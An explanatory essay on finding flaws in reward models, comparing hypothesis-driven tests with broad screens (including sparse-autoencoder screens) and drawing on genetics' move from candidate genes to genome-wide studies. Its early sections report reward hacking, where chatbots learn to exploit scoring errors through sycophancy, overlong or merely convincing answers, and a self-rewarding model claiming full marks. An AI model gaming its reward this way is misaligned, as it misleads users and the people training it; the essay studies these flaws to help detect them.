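# Finding flaws in reward models: broad screens or testing hunches first

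## What is a reward model flaw, and what are the two ways of looking for one?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score for how good the answer is. Companies use these scores to train chatbots. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because the reward model learns from human judgements.

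The scores are often wrong in systematic ways. Reward models have given higher scores for length, for flattery and, in a case from 2026, for three spaces between words, and a chatbot trained on such scores can learn to write that way. Investigators want to find these errors before training begins. Some test a specific suspicion, while others screen thousands of candidate properties at once to see which ones change the score. Geneticists once faced a similar choice between studying a few genes they already suspected and scanning the whole genome for variants associated with a trait.

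### How a reward model learns from pairs

Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the preferred answer in each pair labeled. The labels usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). To build the reward model, developers take an existing language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number at each position in the text. They keep only the number from the end of the answer.

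A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the labels. It is also the basis of the Elo ratings used in chess, as *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out. Each answer has a hidden strength, and each observed preference is a noisy reflection of two strengths. In the form that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and most other accounts use, the probability that a judge prefers answer *a* to answer *b* is

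$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. If *a* scores one point above *b*, the formula gives a 73% chance that the judge prefers *a*. A lead of three points gives 95%.

Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For a pair with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, the quantity to minimise is

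$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 when the preferred answer leads by one point and 1.31 when the rejected answer does, so training always pushes the model to score the preferred answer higher.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change any probability. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure. A score of 4.8 means nothing alone, so the basic test for flaws always compares the scores of two answers to the same prompt, or the scores of one answer before and after some change inside the model.

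Some errors come from the labels. Two reasonable annotators may disagree, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a labeler who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. Other errors come from accidental patterns in the data. Anthropic, an AI company, released a public dataset of about 160,000 preference pairs. A text search of its training portion finds "https://" only in the preferred answer in 199 pairs and only in the rejected answer in 940. A model that could detect only whether an answer contained a link would fit those pairs best by scoring linked answers lower by log(940/199), or about 1.55 points. A real reward model has far more information, but wherever it cannot tell a useful link from a useless one, training favours a flat penalty on links, even though that penalty gives the wrong result in 199 of the pairs.

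### How a language model learns to exploit the errors

With the reward model finished, developers train the language model against it, using a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO). They usually add a restraint, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes for the same method in image generators: a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting point. The goal is to maximise

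$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the copy from before training, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' answers differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

The first term treats an answer that scores well because it is good the same as one that scores well because of an error. The algorithm samples many answers and makes whatever the high scorers have in common more frequent in the next round, so if flattery adds half a point, later answers will flatter more often. The penalty limits how far this can go but doesn't remove the incentive.

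The result is usually called reward hacking. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) lists three documented cases: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), overlong answers, and answers that are more convincing to people but no more accurate. Researchers at Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the exploitation of reward model biases is a known issue in the most capable models.

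A toy experiment shows the mechanism clearly, although it used no trained reward model. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small language model on scores from 0 to 9 that it gave its own answers, with no criteria. The 60 runs had very different results, and one produced a model that declared its own work "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10". The training had selected for text that went with a high rating, such as a claim of full marks.

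### Why a driver is not yet a flaw

A reward driver is any property of an answer that causes a reward model's score to rise or fall. Most drivers, such as staying on topic and writing grammatically, ought to affect the score. A flaw is a driver that people would not endorse on reflection. In 2024, two researchers published a broad screen of the internals of an open reward model with about seven billion parameters, and many of the drivers they found looked like ordinary helpfulness. An investigator who finds a driver therefore still has to judge whether people would want it to affect the score.

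Wang and colleagues turn that judgement into something a computer can calculate. Take an attribute $A$, say bold type. Another language model edits sampled answers to make counterfactual pairs, two answers to one prompt that are meant to differ only in $A$. The reward model's bias towards the attribute is the average difference in score,

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{with } A}) - r(x, y_{\text{without } A})\big]$$

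and $J(A)$ is the share of the same pairs in which a judge picks the answer that has the attribute, with ties counting as half. The judge is a strong language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for people. The attribute counts as a bias when $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$, in other words when the reward model pays for something that the judge would rather not have. Triple spaces between words, on one batch of prompts asking for political opinions, had a reward difference of +0.41 and a judge win rate of 0.03.

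That definition covers only undeserved credit, but reward models can also take points away when they shouldn't. Many people would want a chatbot to admit honestly when it doesn't know something. The reward model in the 2024 screen had an internal feature for the phrase "I don't know", and switching it off raised the score of one answer, which human annotators had preferred, from 4.79 to 6.02.

People can also disagree about whether an attribute is undesirable. After the statistical filtering, Wang and colleagues removed by hand the attributes that people would not find undesirable, which left 17 candidates. One of these, the use of triple spaces, is easy to judge. Another is advising a user who wants a conspiracy theory affirmed to see a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. Many readers would call that good advice, or would at least want to see the answer before deciding.

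### What a sparse autoencoder is

The attributes so far are properties of text, which anyone can read. Some investigators instead look for drivers in the reward model's internal activity, and they need a way to interpret it. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers, often a few thousand, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A single number seldom matches anything a person could name, because networks store more concepts than they have numbers and so represent each concept with an overlapping combination of them.

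A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small extra network that rewrites this activity as a few active features out of a large learned list. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained one on a reward model in the following form. Write $h$ for the layer's list of numbers. Then

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b$$

The first equation turns $h$ into a much longer list $z$, with one entry per feature, and TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The second equation approximates the original activity from the entries that remain. Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ and the offset $b$ to minimise the squared error of this approximation, $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$. Shi and colleagues used 16,384 features, eight times the width of the layer, and let 64 of them be active at a time.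 Because under 0.4% of the features can be active on any one token, each feature tends to specialise. People or a language model then read the passages on which a feature is active and name it.

Feature names can be misleading. One concept can be spread across several features. In the 2024 screen, for example, one feature responded to the "://" after "https" and another to the slash after ".com". Other features don't match any concept that can be named. A feature that is more active in preferred answers than in rejected ones also may not affect the score at all. Investigators check this with ablation, which means switching the feature off inside the model and scoring the same answer again.

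### p-values, false positives and power

Scores vary from prompt to prompt, so a difference between two sets of answers may be due to chance. Suppose an analyst adds bold type to a sample of answers and the score rises by 0.2 points on average. The p-value is the probability of seeing a rise at least that large if bold type had no effect. Analysts choose a threshold in advance, commonly 0.05, and report an effect when the p-value falls below it. With a threshold of 0.05, an attribute that has no effect will pass the test one time in twenty, and the effect reported in that case is called a false positive.

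Power is the probability that a test detects an effect that is really there. It depends on the size of the effect, the amount of data and the strictness of the threshold. Suppose bold type really adds 0.2 points, and the difference varies between pairs with a standard deviation of one point. With 64 counterfactual pairs, a one-sided test at 0.05 detects the effect about 48% of the time. With 512 pairs, it almost always does. But if the analyst tests 16,384 features and makes the threshold 16,384 times stricter to limit false positives, power with 512 pairs falls to about 50%. Testing a single hunch avoids this loss of power but can't detect a flaw that nobody thought of.

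### Two approaches, and two separate choices

In hunch-first testing, an investigator names a suspected flaw and then runs a test designed for it. In a broad screen, the investigator tests every feature in a large list for an effect on reward, with no prior guess about which ones matter.

Researchers in neighbouring fields have made the same distinction. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) complain that earlier work on language models that judge other models' answers mostly examined a small, predefined set of suspected biases and left unknown drivers of the judges' preferences undiscovered. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about the preference data that reward models learn from. Studies have examined attributes such as length and sycophancy, they say, but it is hard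 to extract the relevant features without naming hypotheses first. Both groups used SAEs, but the distinction between broad screens and hunches is not the same as the one between looking inside a model and editing text.

An investigator has to decide whether the hypothesis comes from the analyst or the data and, separately, whether to measure attributes of the text or features inside the model. All four combinations exist.

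Wang and colleagues started with a hypothesis from analysts and tested it on text. They took seven formatting habits that earlier researchers had studied, including bold type, lists and emojis, and measured how each affected the score from Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model then ranked first on RewardBench 2. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture, only bold type raised the score. On 64 prompts asking for how-to guides, lists also raised it strongly, but this may not be a flaw, since numbered steps suit a how-to guide.

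The same paper found the triple spaces by starting from the data, using the same kind of measurement. A language model read sampled answers with their scores and proposed attributes that seemed more common among the high-scoring answers. The researchers did not tell the model they were looking for biases, to avoid steering it towards known ones. One sampled answer happened to contain a typing error, which prompted a series of guesses about typography that led to extra spacing. This is a mixed approach, because the hypotheses come from data but each one is written in plain English and tested separately.

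An analyst can also test a hunch on a reward model's internal features, as Shi and colleagues did after choosing safety as their theme. They ranked the 16,384 features by how differently each one behaved in preferred and rejected answers, asked the language model GPT-4o to rate the top-ranked features for relevance to safety, and kept 32 with the highest rating. The ranking resembles a broad screen, but they used the safety theme to choose which of the top-ranked features to keep. They write that the rating step removes "spurious patterns that are unrelated to safety" even when those patterns distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, so it discards the patterns that someone searching for unknown flaws would want to keep.

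The 2024 screen took both its hypotheses and its measurements from inside the model. It trained SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer, ranked the features by their estimated effect on reward, and only then tried to interpret the strongest ones. This process revealed the penalties for links and for "I don't know".

### An early doubt about screening

As soon as the results of the 2024 screen appeared, a reader questioned the value of that last approach in the comments. The reader asked whether the researchers could have reached the same explanations without an SAE, by looking at the same examples and scores and tinkering with the text. People at AI labs already did this, the reader wrote, and had found very strong flaws such as answer length. In the procedure the reader described, a researcher looks at scored answers and notices, for example, that the high scorers are longer or contain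 "thank you" more often. The researcher then adds length or a "thank you" to an answer and checks whether the score goes up when it should not.

The author who replied conceded that some features had not worked out. Those active on film titles and the names of famous people had a measured effect on reward, but he could not write prompts that exploited them. He also had low expectations for using the current method to find spurious features over a large dataset without supervision, because it had not found all the features that mattered for reward. He thought more computing power, more data and better SAEs would help. The post contained no direct comparison with the reader's procedure.

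He did defend a narrower use of the SAE. When an analyst edits an answer to test a hunch, the edit may change something the analyst did not intend to change. For example, shortening an answer can remove its final full stop, and this reward model gave higher scores to answers with punctuation. A list of the features that appeared or vanished with the edit would reveal such changes. In his view, the SAE helps analysts form hunches and check their tests for unintended changes, but they still have to supply the examples and counterexamples.

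## Why did genetics give up candidate genes for genome-wide screens?

Human DNA varies from person to person at millions of places. Geneticists call a single-letter difference a single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP. A SNP usually comes in two versions, or alleles, and everyone carries two copies, one from each parent. Twin studies attribute about 37% of the variation in people's risk of depression to genes (Flint and Kendler, *The Genetics of Major Depression*, 2014), so some of these differences must affect that risk. Finding them is like finding reward drivers, because the list of possible causes is very long and most have little or no effect.

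Until the mid-2000s most geneticists worked from hunches. Within a few years most had moved to broad screens, which then let them check the old hunches in samples hundreds of times larger.

### How researchers chose candidate genes

Reading DNA was once so expensive that researchers could test only a few variants per person and had to choose which genes to study. According to *Genetic studies of Crohn's disease*, they chose a gene either because they knew something about its function or because it lay in a stretch of DNA that studies of affected families had already linked to the disease. They then read a few variants in that gene in people with the disease (cases) and people without it (controls), and tested whether one allele was more common among the cases.

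The hunches were often sensible. Researchers thought that serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, played a part in depression, so many studied the gene for the protein that clears serotonin away after use. A stretch of DNA near the start of that gene varies between people, with a long form and a short form. This variant was common, easy to read with the methods of the time, and might plausibly change how active the gene was. About 38% of the candidate-gene studies of depression that a later team collected tested it.

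*Replication Publication* (Patterson and Cardon, 2005) describes a similar case in obesity research. The gene *GAD2* helps make a messenger involved in regulating food intake, and it sits in a region of chromosome 10 that researchers already suspected of a link to obesity. A 2003 paper reported suggestive evidence that variants in *GAD2* affect the risk of obesity, and the journal's editors published it partly because the biology fitted well. Two years later, another team examined the gene more thoroughly in much larger groups of patients and couldn't reproduce the result.

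### Why the results were so often wrong

*GAD2* was a typical case. By 2013, a search for genetic association studies of depression returned more than 1,500 papers covering almost 200 genes. Flint and Kendler found that few research groups agreed. *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* compared first reports with later meta-analyses, which pool all the studies on a question. For genetic studies of psychiatric disorders, the meta-analyses supported 6.3% of the significant first reports. *Genetic studies of Crohn's disease* gives an estimate that as many as 95% of the era's candidate findings on complex traits were false.

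A short formula explains much of this. Let α be the significance threshold. Before anyone runs the test, the odds that a significant result will be a real one are

$$\text{odds that a finding is real} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{\text{power}}{\alpha}$$

where the prior odds are the odds that the variant matters at all. With the usual threshold of 0.05 and power of 0.5, a significant result multiplies the prior odds by ten. A researcher who wants to be right ten times for every time they are wrong must therefore start from even odds, which means that half of their hunches must be correct before they collect any data. For a variant picked at random, the prior odds might be 1 to 100,000, and a significant result would raise them only to 1 in 10,000.

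Montgomery (2020), in *Lessons from molecular genetic studies on reporting false-positive results*, concludes that biological knowledge did not put candidate-gene researchers much nearer the first situation than the second, although they had assumed it did. Variants in plausible genes were no more likely to affect common diseases than variants elsewhere, which suggests that "we knew less about the biology than we thought".

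Small samples made things worse. In a depression screen with 135,458 cases, each copy of the strongest single variant was associated with 4.4% higher odds of depression (an odds ratio of 1.044). To detect an effect of that size with 80% power at a significance threshold of 0.05, a study needs about 34,100 people. *Reporting of Human Genome Epidemiology (HuGE) association studies* found that only about a tenth of published studies had more than 1,000. In one group of 103 candidate studies from 2000 to 2009, the median was 345. A study of that size has about 6% power to detect the depression variant, barely more than the 5% false-positive rate, so a significant result is almost no evidence of a real association.

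Researchers also had many ways to analyse the same data. *Genetic risk factors of ME/CFS* describes a study that compared nine variants in one gene between 40 patients with chronic fatigue syndrome and 42 controls. Four variants had p-values below 0.05, but none passed the threshold of about 0.006 (0.05/9) that corrects for nine tests. None of the four showed any sign of an effect in UK Biobank, a health database of about half a million British volunteers, where their p-values were 0.96, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.97.

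When simple associations failed to replicate, many depression researchers turned to interactions between genes and environment. An influential paper of the early 2000s reported that the short form of the serotonin variant made people more vulnerable to stressful events. This multiplied the possible tests, because researchers could now pair each variant with childhood abuse, poverty, bereavement or any other hardship. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* notes that such studies tended to report large interactions from modest samples, and that researchers had several outcomes and measures of environment to choose from.

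Journals then published the positive results more readily. Among those 103 interaction studies, 96% of the new claims were statistically significant, but only 27% of the attempts to replicate earlier claims were. The failed replications also had larger samples than the successful ones, the reverse of what a real effect would produce.

### How a genome-wide association study works

A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, tests variants across the whole genome without choosing genes in advance. *Genomic Investigations of Spoken and Written Language Abilities* traces the rise of GWAS to DNA microarrays, chips that from the early 2000s made it cheap to read very large numbers of SNPs at once. For example, Strom, Verhulst and colleagues (2026) combined 36 groups of participants in *Genome-wide association study of major anxiety disorders in 122,341 European-ancestry cases*, which also included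 729,881 people without an anxiety disorder.

Researchers first clean the data by discarding samples and SNPs that the chip read badly and removing close relatives. Software then fills in many SNPs that the chip didn't cover by matching each person's DNA against a reference collection of more complete genomes. Strom and colleagues ended up with 7.2 million SNPs.

Next, researchers fit a separate regression for every SNP. For a disease, it usually takes the form

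$$\log\frac{P(\text{case})}{1 - P(\text{case})} = a + b\,g + (\text{terms for sex, age and ancestry})$$

where $g$ is the number of copies of one allele that a person carries (0, 1 or 2) and $e^{b}$ is the odds ratio. The ancestry terms guard against population stratification, in which an allele seems to matter only because it is common in a group that has more of the disease for other reasons. Each regression gives an odds ratio and a p-value. If the data come from several groups of people, a meta-analysis combines the estimates and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

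Researchers then keep the SNPs with p-values below a very strict threshold. People inherit DNA in blocks, so one real effect usually makes many neighbouring SNPs significant. Researchers count each cluster as one location, or locus. Strom and colleagues found 58 independent signals.

Finally, they test these signals in new people. The genetic testing company 23andMe had data on 1,175,012 customers who reported an anxiety disorder and 1,956,379 who did not. Of the 58 signals, 55 were testable there. All 55 had effects in the same direction as before, and 51 were significant at 0.05/55, or about 0.0009. This last step is a set of hunch-first tests, with 55 specific hypotheses taken from the screen, so the threshold had to allow for only 55 tests.

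### Where the threshold of 5×10⁻⁸ comes from

The threshold in the first stage is so strict because the number of tests is so large. If a million variants have no effect and a researcher tests each one at 0.05, about 50,000 will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. With $m$ tests at a threshold of $0.05/m$ each, the chance of even one false positive can be no greater than the sum of the individual chances:

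$$m \times \frac{0.05}{m} = 0.05$$

To apply this, geneticists had to decide what $m$ was. It isn't simply the number of SNPs on the chip, since neighbouring SNPs largely repeat each other's information. The HapMap project, an international survey of common genetic variation, estimated that testing every common variant in a stretch of 500,000 letters amounts to about 150 independent tests in people of European descent. The genome has about three billion letters, or 6,000 such stretches, and 6,000 times 150 is 900,000. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* uses this reasoning to arrive at 900,000 to 1,000,000 tests. Rounding up gives

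$$\frac{0.05}{1{,}000{,}000} = 5 \times 10^{-8}$$

*Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* credits the proposal of this figure to Risch and Merikangas.

Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, used real genotypes to check the significance threshold. They shuffled the labels so that any remaining association was due to chance (a permutation test), and found the threshold at which only 5% of shuffles produced a false positive. They repeated this with denser and denser sets of SNPs and extrapolated to complete coverage, which gave a threshold of about 7.2×10⁻⁸, equivalent to correcting for roughly 700,000 independent tests.

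For its landmark 2007 GWAS, the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium based its significance threshold on prior odds instead. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* reconstructs the argument with the formula above. The consortium assumed prior odds of 1 to 100,000 and power of 0.5, and wanted 10 to 1 odds that a finding was real. Solving for α gives 5×10⁻⁷. The consortium reported 21 associations at that threshold, and other researchers have since replicated nearly all of them. The field later settled on the stricter 5×10⁻⁸.

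The number of variants a study finds depends heavily on the threshold. Montgomery cites a study of endometriosis, a disease of the womb lining, with 17,045 cases. It found 14 independent risk variants at a threshold of 5×10⁻⁸, while 24,431 variants passed a threshold of 0.05.

The loss of power from a stricter threshold is smaller than one might expect. The sample a test needs is roughly proportional to

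$$\frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\text{power}})^2}{(\text{effect size})^2}$$

where $z_{\alpha}$ is the number of standard errors by which a result must differ from zero to pass, and $z_{\text{power}}$ is 0.84 for 80% power. A two-sided threshold of 0.05 requires 1.96 standard errors, and 5×10⁻⁸ requires 5.45. The top of the fraction rises from 7.8 to 39.6. Making the threshold a million times stricter therefore requires about five times the sample. Halving the effect size requires four times the sample at any threshold. For the strongest depression variant, the 34,100 people needed to test a single hunch become about 172,000 for the whole genome. Small effects had made even the single test unaffordable for most research groups.

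### What the screens showed about the old candidates

Once these large datasets existed, researchers could check the old hunches against them. In 2010 three researchers reported on GWAS articles published up to August 2008, of which 100 addressed earlier candidates. Keeping one result per gene and trait, they found 291 candidate associations with a p-value below 0.05 in the new data. Of these, 108 had p-values below 0.001 and 41 had p-values below 10⁻⁷, about the level geneticists then expected for a new discovery.

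The 41 are 14% of the list, but the replication rate across the candidate literature was probably much lower, because candidates with p-values above 0.05 never entered the list and many articles reported only the candidates that looked promising. However, the early screens missed real effects. With 1,000 cases and 1,000 controls, a GWAS had only a 12% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.5 at a significance threshold of 10⁻⁷ for an allele with a frequency of 10%.

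The candidates that survived had large effects. For diseases and other yes-or-no traits, the 22 candidates that passed 10⁻⁷ had a median odds ratio of 2.91, compared with 1.30 for the 60 new associations that the same GWAS articles reported at that level. The researchers also examined the history of 32 of the 41 survivors and found that all but one had more than a plausible story behind them. These had at least one of three kinds of direct support: a rare mutation in the gene was known to cause a related condition, family studies had pointed to the region, or the trait was the level of the protein that the gene encodes.

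In 2019, a team tested the depression candidates much more thoroughly. They identified 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times each, 16 of which had one clearly favoured variant. They registered their main analyses in advance. They used eight measures of depression, from lifetime diagnosis to current severity, with samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people depending on the measure. They also used five measures of hardship to test for interactions with the variants. Their significance threshold was 0.05/16, or about 0.003, which was lenient because it corrected for the number of variants but not for the dozens of ways they tested each one.

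One variant, in the gene *COMT*, passed, and each copy of the allele was associated with a current severity score about 1.7% lower. With about 120 tests of direct effects, chance alone would produce 0.4 such results on average. None of the roughly 500 interaction tests passed. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were. *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* reports the same result for the most-studied candidates in schizophrenia.

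Defenders of candidate genes had argued that very large studies measure depression too crudely to detect these genes' effects. The 2019 team tested this by simulation and found that, even if half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports had been assigned at random, their sample would almost certainly have revealed any effects large enough for the older, smaller studies to detect. The data were also good enough to show that childhood trauma raises the odds of depression by about 66%. The strict correction needed when testing the whole genome can't explain the failure either, because the team corrected for only 16 tests. The simplest explanation is that most of the candidate-gene hypotheses were wrong.

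### How geneticists changed the rules on replication

The early GWAS researchers knew the part of this history that had come out by then, and they didn't want to repeat it with a million variants at a time. In 2007 a working group of geneticists, statisticians, epidemiologists and journal editors published standards for replication. A replication study should examine the same trait, or a very similar one, in a comparable population, with enough people to detect the effect, and report the result for every variant tested. Researchers should expect the effect to shrink the second time, because first reports tend to be lucky overestimates (the "winner's curse").

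The group set strict standards for what counts as replicating a finding. Several teams had claimed to confirm a link between the gene *DTNBP1* and schizophrenia, but they had reported different risk alleles. Under these standards, a replication should test the original variant or one that people almost always inherit with it. An association elsewhere in the gene counts only if researchers have data showing that different patterns of inheritance explain both results.

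The group still let researchers apply a less strict threshold to variants they had good reason to suspect, provided they declared this before the analysis began. It also urged journals to publish sound negative results, and it held candidate studies and genome-wide studies to largely the same standards. It did not require a replication in every first report, as long as the authors made clear that their findings were preliminary.

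Findings have replicated far more often since then. In 2021 two researchers compared earlier GWAS of nine traits with later, independent ones in UK Biobank. Of 6,289 variants that were significant in the earlier studies (p < 5×10⁻⁸), 5,343, or 85.0%, replicated, meaning they met the same threshold in UK Biobank with an effect in the same direction. The rate was 94.8% for measured quantities such as blood pressure and 58.1% for diseases. Low statistical power may explain many of the disease failures, because nearly all disease variants with odds ratios of at least 1.2 replicated and most of the weaker ones didn't. The count also includes neighbouring variants that people inherit together, so it represents far fewer than 5,343 separate successes.

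*Novel Parkinson's Disease Genetic Risk Factors Within and Across European Populations* (Leonard, 2025) found a similar rate by counting loci. Of the 78 loci from a major earlier analysis, 66 (84.6%) were again significant at 5×10⁻⁸. The two analyses shared some cohorts, so this is a weaker test. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the 6.3% for early psychiatric genetics, which came from meta-analyses, but the gap is much too wide for a difference in method to explain.

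Replication can still fail when the population changes. Strom and colleagues also checked their anxiety signals in African American veterans, and only 27 of the 53 available had effects in the same direction, about as many as expected by chance. This doesn't show that the original signals were false, because the sample had only 5,664 cases and the blocks in which people inherit DNA differ between populations.

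### What the screens missed and some hunches found

Genome-wide screens didn't work for every disorder at first. Flint and Kendler reviewed nine GWAS of depression, the largest with 9,240 cases, and concluded that none had robustly identified a locus. One study, which started with 353 cases, had claimed a discovery, but no other study found the signal, and Flint and Kendler judged it probably false. The largest study had about 90% power to detect odds ratios of 1.2 or more, so its failure to find any meant that few or no common variants have effects that large. It had almost no chance of detecting the much smaller effects that do exist.

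Genome-wide studies of depression began finding loci once their samples grew. According to *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025), the previous largest analysis had about 371,000 cases and found 243 loci. The new one had 688,808 cases and found 635, using the same threshold at which earlier, smaller studies had found none.

A significant locus is also only a region of DNA. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so it is hard to tell from a GWAS which of them matters or which gene it acts on, and most of the signals lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins. The 2025 depression study found 635 loci, but strong statistical evidence of a causal role for only 24 variants, near three genes. The several methods it used to link loci to genes mostly gave different genes. Candidate-gene studies had the advantage of starting from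 a proposed mechanism, although it was usually wrong.

Some of the hunches were right. *Genetics of Cardiovascular Disease* lists *APOE* for cholesterol, *APOA5* for blood fats and *MC4R* for body weight as lasting achievements of the candidate era. *Genetic and Epigenetic Approaches to Opioid Use Disorder* reports that large screens have confirmed *OPRM1*, the obvious candidate for opioid addiction because it encodes the receptor that opioids act on. Two other candidates, *OPRD1* and *DRD2*, did not reach genome-wide significance for that disorder.

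In depression research, pooling the old studies didn't reliably separate good hunches from bad ones. Flint and Kendler tabulated meta-analyses of 26 candidate genes, and seven genes had a p-value below 0.05, where chance would give one or two. But a meta-analysis of published studies carries over any bias in which studies got published. The 2019 team tested five of the seven genes, and none held up.

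*DRD2*, which encodes a dopamine receptor, was one of the 18 depression candidates. In 2019 its most studied variant showed no clear association with depression, although the gene as a whole showed a signal in one of the two main datasets. In the 2025 screen it had the strongest gene-level association of all 18,737 genes tested. About 8% of genes had a significant association, so 18 genes picked at random would include one or two of them on average, but would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including the top gene. In the same screen, the targets of antidepressant drugs were more strongly associated with depression than chance would predict. The biology behind the hunches seems to have been partly right, but not enough to identify the right variants or predict how small their effects would be.

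Testing hunches about genes worked best in research on drug response. Pjevac, Bon and Dolžan (2026), in *Repositioning candidate gene approaches in the post-GWAS era*, point to *CYP2C19*, whose enzyme converts the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel into its active form, so patients with faulty copies get less protection after receiving a stent. Another gene, *DPYD*, encodes an enzyme that breaks down a common type of chemotherapy, and people who lack it face two to four times the risk of severe poisoning. Both genes have large effects, with few steps between gene and outcome. Even so, early studies of them gave inconsistent results, and doctors began to use the findings only after larger studies had confirmed the effects. Pjevac and colleagues want researchers to start candidate studies from genome-wide or similar evidence, register their hypotheses, plan for realistic effect sizes, correct for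 multiple tests and replicate in new patients.

### Breadth, larger samples or stricter rules?

Genetics adopted broad screens, huge samples and strict rules within a few years of each other, so no one can say exactly how much each helped. However, a few comparisons hold some of these factors constant.

As samples grew, the number of loci found by genome-wide screens for depression rose from zero to 635, while the screens' breadth and significance threshold stayed the same. Without large samples, switching from candidate genes to screens would have eliminated many false findings but found almost nothing in their place.

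A stricter significance threshold could have removed most of the false findings without a genome-wide screen. Montgomery argues that candidate studies should use the genome-wide threshold even when they test only a few variants, because choosing variants by biological plausibility didn't improve the odds. Had researchers done that from the start, most of the 1,500 depression papers would have had nothing significant to report, but researchers still wouldn't have found the genes that matter.

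The benefit of breadth is clearest where candidates and new variants were tested on the same data at the same threshold. In the GWAS articles up to 2008, 60 of the 82 robust associations with diseases and other yes-or-no traits (73%) were in places that nobody had proposed. Breadth mattered most for the diseases that experts understood least. Every robust locus for coronary artery disease and cancer was new, while the only one for Alzheimer's disease was *APOE*, which was already the subject of 797 papers.

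A screen also makes separate candidate studies hard to justify on cost. *Robust Findings From 25 Years of PTSD Genetics Research* notes that a GWAS typically covers all the candidate variants along with millions of others. A researcher with a good hunch about a variant can look it up in the screen's results and apply a less strict threshold to that one test, as the 2007 standards allowed.

The failure of candidate genes doesn't make testing hunches a poor method in general. *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies*, the source of the 6.3% figure for psychiatric genetics, also looked at cognitive and behavioural studies of the same disorders, where later meta-analyses supported 86.4% of the significant first reports. Depression genetics combined tiny effects with poor prior knowledge, which is about the worst case for testing hunches in small samples. Reward models may suit hunches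 better, since an investigator can generate thousands of test answers with some computing time and can change one thing in an answer to see the effect. How well hunches work there depends on how often people correctly guess what a reward model scores highly, and on how large the effects are when they do.

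## How is a hunch about a reward model tested, and what have hunches found?

An investigator with a hunch about a reward model can test it by running an experiment, whereas geneticists testing a candidate gene could only compare people who already carried different alleles. An experiment on a few hundred answers takes few resources.

### From a suspicion to a number

Suppose an analyst suspects that a reward model gives extra credit for flattery. The analyst first states the attribute precisely enough for someone else to apply it, for example "opens with a sentence praising the question". A language model then adds such a sentence to each of a set of sampled answers and leaves the rest alone. The reward model scores both versions of every answer, and the average difference estimates $R(A)$, the measure of bias that Wang and colleagues use. Five pairs with made-up scores show the arithmetic:

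| Prompt | Without praise | With praise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.9 | +0.9 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | +0.4 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.8 |

The differences add up to 2.5, so the mean is 0.5 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 0.5-point lead gives the flattering version a 62% chance of winning. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.39, and dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 0.18. The mean is about 2.8 standard errors above zero, which for five pairs gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.047.

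If the edit changed only the praise, then praise raises this reward model's score. This is a flaw if people, or a judge the analyst trusts, pick the flattering version in fewer than half of the same pairs.

Some researchers count wins instead of averaging scores. In the example, the reward model favours praise in four pairs out of five, or 80%. A win rate lets researchers compare reward models that use different scales, but it doesn't show whether the typical margin is a hundredth of a point or three points.

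### When a rewrite changes more than its target

The method's weak point is the edit, which can change more than the analyst intends, as when shortening an answer also removes a full stop. Comparing unedited answers that already differ is usually worse. If the gloomy film reviews in a collection also contain more typing errors, the gap in average score between cheerful and gloomy reviews combines the effects of mood and spelling.

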